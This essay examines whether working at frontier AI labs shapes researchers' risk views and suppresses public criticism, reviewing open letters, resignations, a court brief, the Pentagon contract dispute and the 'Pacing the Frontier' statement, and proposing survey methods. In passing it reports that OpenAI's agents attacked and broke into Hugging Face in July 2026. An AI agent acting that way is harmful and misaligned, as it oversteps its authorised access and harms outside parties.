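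If he is right, the before-and-after study would understate the effect. The outsiders in the example became less worried by five points over two years. Suppose two of those points came from reading and talking to lab staff whose jobs had influenced them. Subtracting all five from the insiders' change would then give an effect of five points, when the true figure is seven. The study could even find no difference between insiders and outsiders because the labs had influenced both equally.

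Habryka offered this as his own impression, without data, and his premise depends heavily on how researchers are weighted by talent. If 40 of 100 safety researchers work at labs, counting each of them as twice as talented as the average outsider raises the labs' share from 40 to 57 per cent, a majority. Some weighting is reasonable because the labs can afford to hire very capable people, but anyone who judges talent partly by where a person works will exaggerate the labs' share.

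Even if the premise is true, the conclusion needs more support. Talented people at labs might be the field's best-informed members, in which case others should give their opinions extra weight. The anonymous experts and Paul Christiano also thought that incentives or conformity had shaped opinions at the labs, but they were describing people who work there, whereas Habryka's claim requires the influence to spread to people no lab pays.

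One test would be to ask safety researchers where their risk estimates came from. If most researchers outside the labs said they were deferring to particular people, and those people mostly worked at labs, that would strongly support the claim. If outsiders could point to published results and explain how much each had changed their estimates, that would weaken it somewhat. People don't always know where their opinions came from, so it would help to compare their answers with what they wrote before and after prominent lab researchers changed their views.

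Another test would compare safety researchers with people who have similar technical knowledge but few ties to the labs, such as specialists in computer security or the control of industrial systems. Both groups could read the same evidence about a model, with the developer's name removed, and judge how hard such systems would be to control. Habryka thought it might be healthier if several established fields worked on AI safety in their own terms, even with worse tools, because they would be harder to take over through outside incentives. If the outside specialists were consistently more pessimistic than the safety researchers, that would fit his claim, although they might also know less about AI.

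A change in the labs' incentives would be a better test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman agreed. If the labs influence how pessimistic the rest of the field is, researchers elsewhere should have become more pessimistic after the two chief executives spoke, even if they had learned nothing new about AI. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave everyone another reason to worry. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need risk estimates from before the July attack, between the attack and Amodei's statement, and after the statement.

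## Whether lab employees criticise their employers in public

It is easier to check whether lab jobs suppress criticism than whether they change beliefs. Lab employees' public statements are on record, but nobody has tracked their private risk estimates over time.

To interpret a researcher's public statement, we need to know whether she still worked at the lab, whether she gave her name, and whether she was criticising the technology, the industry or her own employer. She risks little by calling AI dangerous if her chief executive says the same, but she may risk her job and her unvested equity by calling her own lab careless. So if labs suppress criticism, it should mainly be current employees who avoid criticising their employer under their own names, while anonymous and former employees keep criticising. If lab jobs changed people's beliefs instead, all of these groups would be quieter,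 since someone whose concerns had faded would have nothing critical to say, even anonymously or after leaving.

| Statement | Current or former staff | Named or anonymous | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on extinction risk, 2023 | Current lab heads, among others | Named | The technology |
| Jan Leike's resignation posts, May 2024 | Former | Named | His former employer |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | 5 current, 8 former | 7 named, 6 anonymous | The industry |
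| Court brief on OpenAI's restructuring, April 2025 | 12 former | Named | Their former employer |
| Joshua Achiam on OpenAI's subpoenas, October 2025 | Current | Named | His own employer |
| Posts on OpenAI's Pentagon contract, early 2026 | Current | Named | Their own employer |
| Caitlin Kalinowski on the same contract, March 2026 | Former | Named | Her former employer |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Current | 867 named, 267 anonymous at launch | The industry |
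| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Former | Named | Both his former employers |

These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so the table can't show how common each kind of statement is.

### The 2023 statement and the "right to warn" letter

Signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. An employee of one of their labs who signed was agreeing with her boss, so her signature is weak evidence that she could have disagreed with him.

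The statement may still have made it easier for employees to speak up. The Center for AI Safety wrote in a preface that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. Afterwards, an employee who feared extinction could point out that her chief executive had signed too. But that would not have helped her say that her own lab was making extinction more likely.

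In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold them accountable. They asked companies to commit to four things:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
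- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

Eight of the signers had left the labs, and six of them gave their names. Of the five who still worked at a lab, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all OpenAI employees, signed anonymously.

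This is the pattern we would expect if fear of reprisal kept staff quiet, and the signers wrote that some of them feared retaliation. The numbers are small, though. If the seven named signers had been chosen at random from the 13, they would have included at most one of the five current employees about 9 per cent of the time. Nanda risked less than a named OpenAI employee would have, because the signers addressed AI companies in general and the recent scandal over exit agreements was about OpenAI.

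### Critics who had left

Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, a month before the letter. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and had reached a breaking point, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). By his own account, then, an outsider who had taken his position at OpenAI as a sign that he approved of its priorities would have been wrong. He ended by telling the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture, so he evidently thought insiders could still influence the company.

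Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike, resigned the same week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. According to *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024), he had led the board's attempt to remove Altman six months earlier. He may have changed his mind or been polite. A departing employee's praise can be as hard to interpret as silence, particularly when he may have promised not to criticise the company.

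It can also be hard to tell whom a critic means. When the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left OpenAI that month, she wrote that tech companies "in general" can divide and so weaken the people who try to hold them accountable. Her statement was literally about the industry, but Goldman took it as a suggestion about OpenAI.

Krueger was more direct in April 2025, when she and 11 other former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to accept their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Most of the 12 had worked on AI safety or policy. They argued that removing the non-profit's control of the company "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). The judge declined, saying the brief contained factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions. Less than two weeks after they filed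 it, Fortune reported on an open letter against the restructuring. Its signers included Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021.

One of the 12, Todor Markov, added his own declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his knowledge of the exit agreements, and he called OpenAI's Charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer the allegations about Altman. OpenAI said that its non-profit would remain, and that its for-profit arm would take the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

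Markov was one of those employees, so he had an interest in a competitor's success. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, which would lose value if Musk won. His case is further evidence that owning equity doesn't keep everyone quiet.

Leike and Daniel Ziegler, a signer of the 2024 letter, had also moved to Anthropic by July 2026. Someone who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can criticise OpenAI without endangering her new job, and her new managers may even be pleased. Her statements about Anthropic are better evidence of how freely she can speak.

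Critics who left in 2025 and 2026 had different objections. The economist Tom Cunningham objected to pressure on OpenAI's research, and Coxon objected to the race to build superintelligence. Many others left without a public complaint that reached the news. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (August 2026) listed the departures of OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams. People leave jobs for many reasons, so a departure alone shouldn't count as criticism.

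### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signers that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 people on it, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,224 by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August.

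The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

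Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the petition, which Anthropic said it supported. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so.

One reading is that lab staff still worry about danger and speak freely about it. Many signers added comments under their own names, and some went well beyond what their companies had said. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

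The other reading is that staff speak freely where management agrees. Altman had already said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Participation was also highest at the lab whose chief executive had signed. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of signers on the first evening by each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

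| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Selection could explain this difference too, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic. The Google figure is also unreliable, because some signers worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, but the headcount is far too small to cover the whole company. More than 90 per cent of the staff at each company had not signed by that evening. Some of them must have disagreed with the statement, and others may not have seen it.

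Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. He was sure that "everyone's communications teams fought hard" over its wording, though he gave no evidence. If he was right, the companies endorsed the statement and also influenced the wording their employees signed. Mowshowitz partly agreed that the language was soft, but thought a blunter text would have lost many signers.

The comments are more useful than the number of signatures, because people wrote them individually. Of the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy, only one explicitly criticises the writer's own company. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and said these dynamics make catastrophe much more likely. Most of the others wrote about competition, governments or the speed of progress, perhaps because the statement was about the whole industry. None of the five anonymous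 commenters criticised their own employer, although they had less to fear.

Some of the 267 anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, and they had little reason to hide their support from management, because their chief executive had signed the same statement. They may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse. If so, fear of management may not explain all the anonymity in the 2024 letter either.

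Management may also have agreed partly because staff pressed it to. Anthropic spoke before its staff did, publishing research in June that argued the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. The order is less clear at OpenAI. Employees had been signing before the company gave its endorsement, but the Hugging Face attack had shaken Altman too.

Both readings predict many signatures, so a high count doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ about what happens when staff object to something their managers defend.

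### Named employees who criticised their own lab

In October 2025 Joshua Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI while he was its head of mission alignment, whose job was to keep the company to its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Earlier that day Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small policy non-profit Encode, had accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. A sheriff's deputy had come to Calvin's home with a subpoena in which OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, the Californian AI safety law. Achiam wrote that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great" (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He added that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

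Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal way to find out whether Encode was working with the company's competitors. Achiam's posts show that a senior employee could publicly contradict an executive. But Achiam, the head of mission alignment, thought his fairly mild criticism might end his career, and less senior colleagues who read his post may have concluded that speaking out would be risky for them too.

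Four months later, OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He still worked at OpenAI when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in late July 2026, but he had left by mid-August. OpenAI may have sidelined him for his criticism, or it may have reorganised for other reasons and given him a job he wanted. Knowing what he thought of the new role and whether OpenAI had planned the change before October would help decide between these explanations.

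A larger dispute began in late February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Anthropic had just refused a similar contract because it didn't explicitly prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Altman had backed Anthropic's position earlier that week. Before OpenAI announced its deal, 96 of its employees signed a letter urging their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, according to Gizmodo. In TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, signers say government pressure on the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

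At that point the employees were asking management to keep doing what it was doing. Once OpenAI had signed the contract, anyone who repeated the demand was criticising the company. At least three did so under their own names or publicly questioned the deal:

- Leo Gao, a safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI had let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to make the limits look stricter, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).
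- Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think "this deal was worth it". His post drew nearly 500,000 views, according to Fortune (2026).
- Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, wanted independent lawyers to examine the revised contract.

Fear isn't the only possible explanation for the fall from 96 people to three. Signing an organised letter takes much less effort and courage than writing a post alone, and some of the 96 may have found the contract's limits acceptable. Boaz Barak, who also works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, publicly defended the deal and said Anthropic had expected too much from contract language.

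Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and within days he announced new contract terms. Customers were also leaving for Anthropic's chatbot, so the staff may have had little to do with the change. McLaughlin later said he was "incredibly proud to work somewhere where people can speak their mind", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. He, Gao and Wang were all still at OpenAI in July, but OpenAI dismissed Wang in the autumn in the dispute over confidential information.

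Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over the contract in March, but her criticism was no harsher than what Gao wrote while he still worked there. She said that the company had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", and called it "a governance concern first and foremost", according to Futurism's *Open Season*. She also said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The American Bazaar, 2026).

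The anonymous critics were not noticeably blunter either. A current employee who spoke to CNN anonymously said that colleagues felt the company had rushed the contract, but blamed part of the problem on how OpenAI had communicated it. If fear were holding back most of the criticism, we would expect harsher words from people who had left or had hidden their names. But this was one controversy with only a few speakers, and Kalinowski may be naturally more diplomatic than Gao.

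Tomek Korbak of OpenAI and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also criticised their labs while they worked there. OpenAI later dismissed Korbak along with Wang, but denied punishing either of them for raising concerns.

These cases show that some named employees do criticise their own lab, but they are few compared with the number who signed statements that management supported. OpenAI's largest open revolt also supported its chief executive. In November 2023, hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back.

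### Measuring criticism that nobody hears

A count of public statements doesn't measure how much criticism people kept to themselves. Suppose 200 employees of one lab think it is behaving recklessly, and ten say so in public. At a second lab only ten employees think so, and all ten speak. Both labs have ten public critics, but 190 employees at the first kept their criticism to themselves. A rise in the count is just as ambiguous, because staff may have become freer to speak, found more to criticise, or grown in number.

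The same people can also appear more than once. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright signed both the "right to warn" letter and the 2025 court brief. The two lists have 25 signatures in total but at most 21 people, and the number could be lower if any of the anonymous signers later joined the brief.

Some employees are silent because they don't know there is anything to criticise. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee who signed the brief, suspected that "almost nobody" at the company knew about the subpoenas until Calvin described them, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

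An anonymous survey could measure unspoken criticism more directly by asking employees whether they have a serious criticism of how their lab handles risk, whether they have published it, and if not, why not. People might still worry that their employer could identify them. To protect them, the survey could have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so that no single "yes" would prove anything about the person who gave it.

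Suppose 400 employees take part and 240 answer "yes" when asked whether they have a serious unpublished criticism. About 200 of them will have tossed heads and had to say "yes". The other 40 came from the 200 or so who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of the staff have such a criticism:

(240 − 200) / 200 = 0.20

The coin makes the result less precise. With 400 people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. The survey would also need a comparison with researchers outside the labs, who may keep some criticism to themselves too. If 20 per cent of outsiders also had a serious criticism they hadn't published, the result would be weaker evidence that labs quiet their employees. The survey would still miss people like Ruth, who no longer have a criticism to report.

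Another method is to compare what people said before and after they left. In July 2026, while working at Anthropic, Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request to the government about the whole industry. When he left in September, he accused his two employers directly. In 2022 Hilton corrected what he saw as misconceptions about OpenAI in a post that its leaders had reviewed, and by 2025 he was opposing the company's restructuring in court.

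Neither comparison can show that the job had kept these men quiet. People often resign because they have become more critical, so their statements would get harsher around that time even if they had always been free to speak. OpenAI also changed a lot between 2022 and 2025. A better study would compare people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job in another city, with colleagues who stayed during the same months. If the leavers became much more critical in public and the stayers did not, the job had probably kept the leavers from speaking freely.

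Private messages sent before a person left would be even better evidence, because they can show what the person thought at the time. One example is the 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not said everything they thought. OpenAI published it only because of its legal dispute with Musk.
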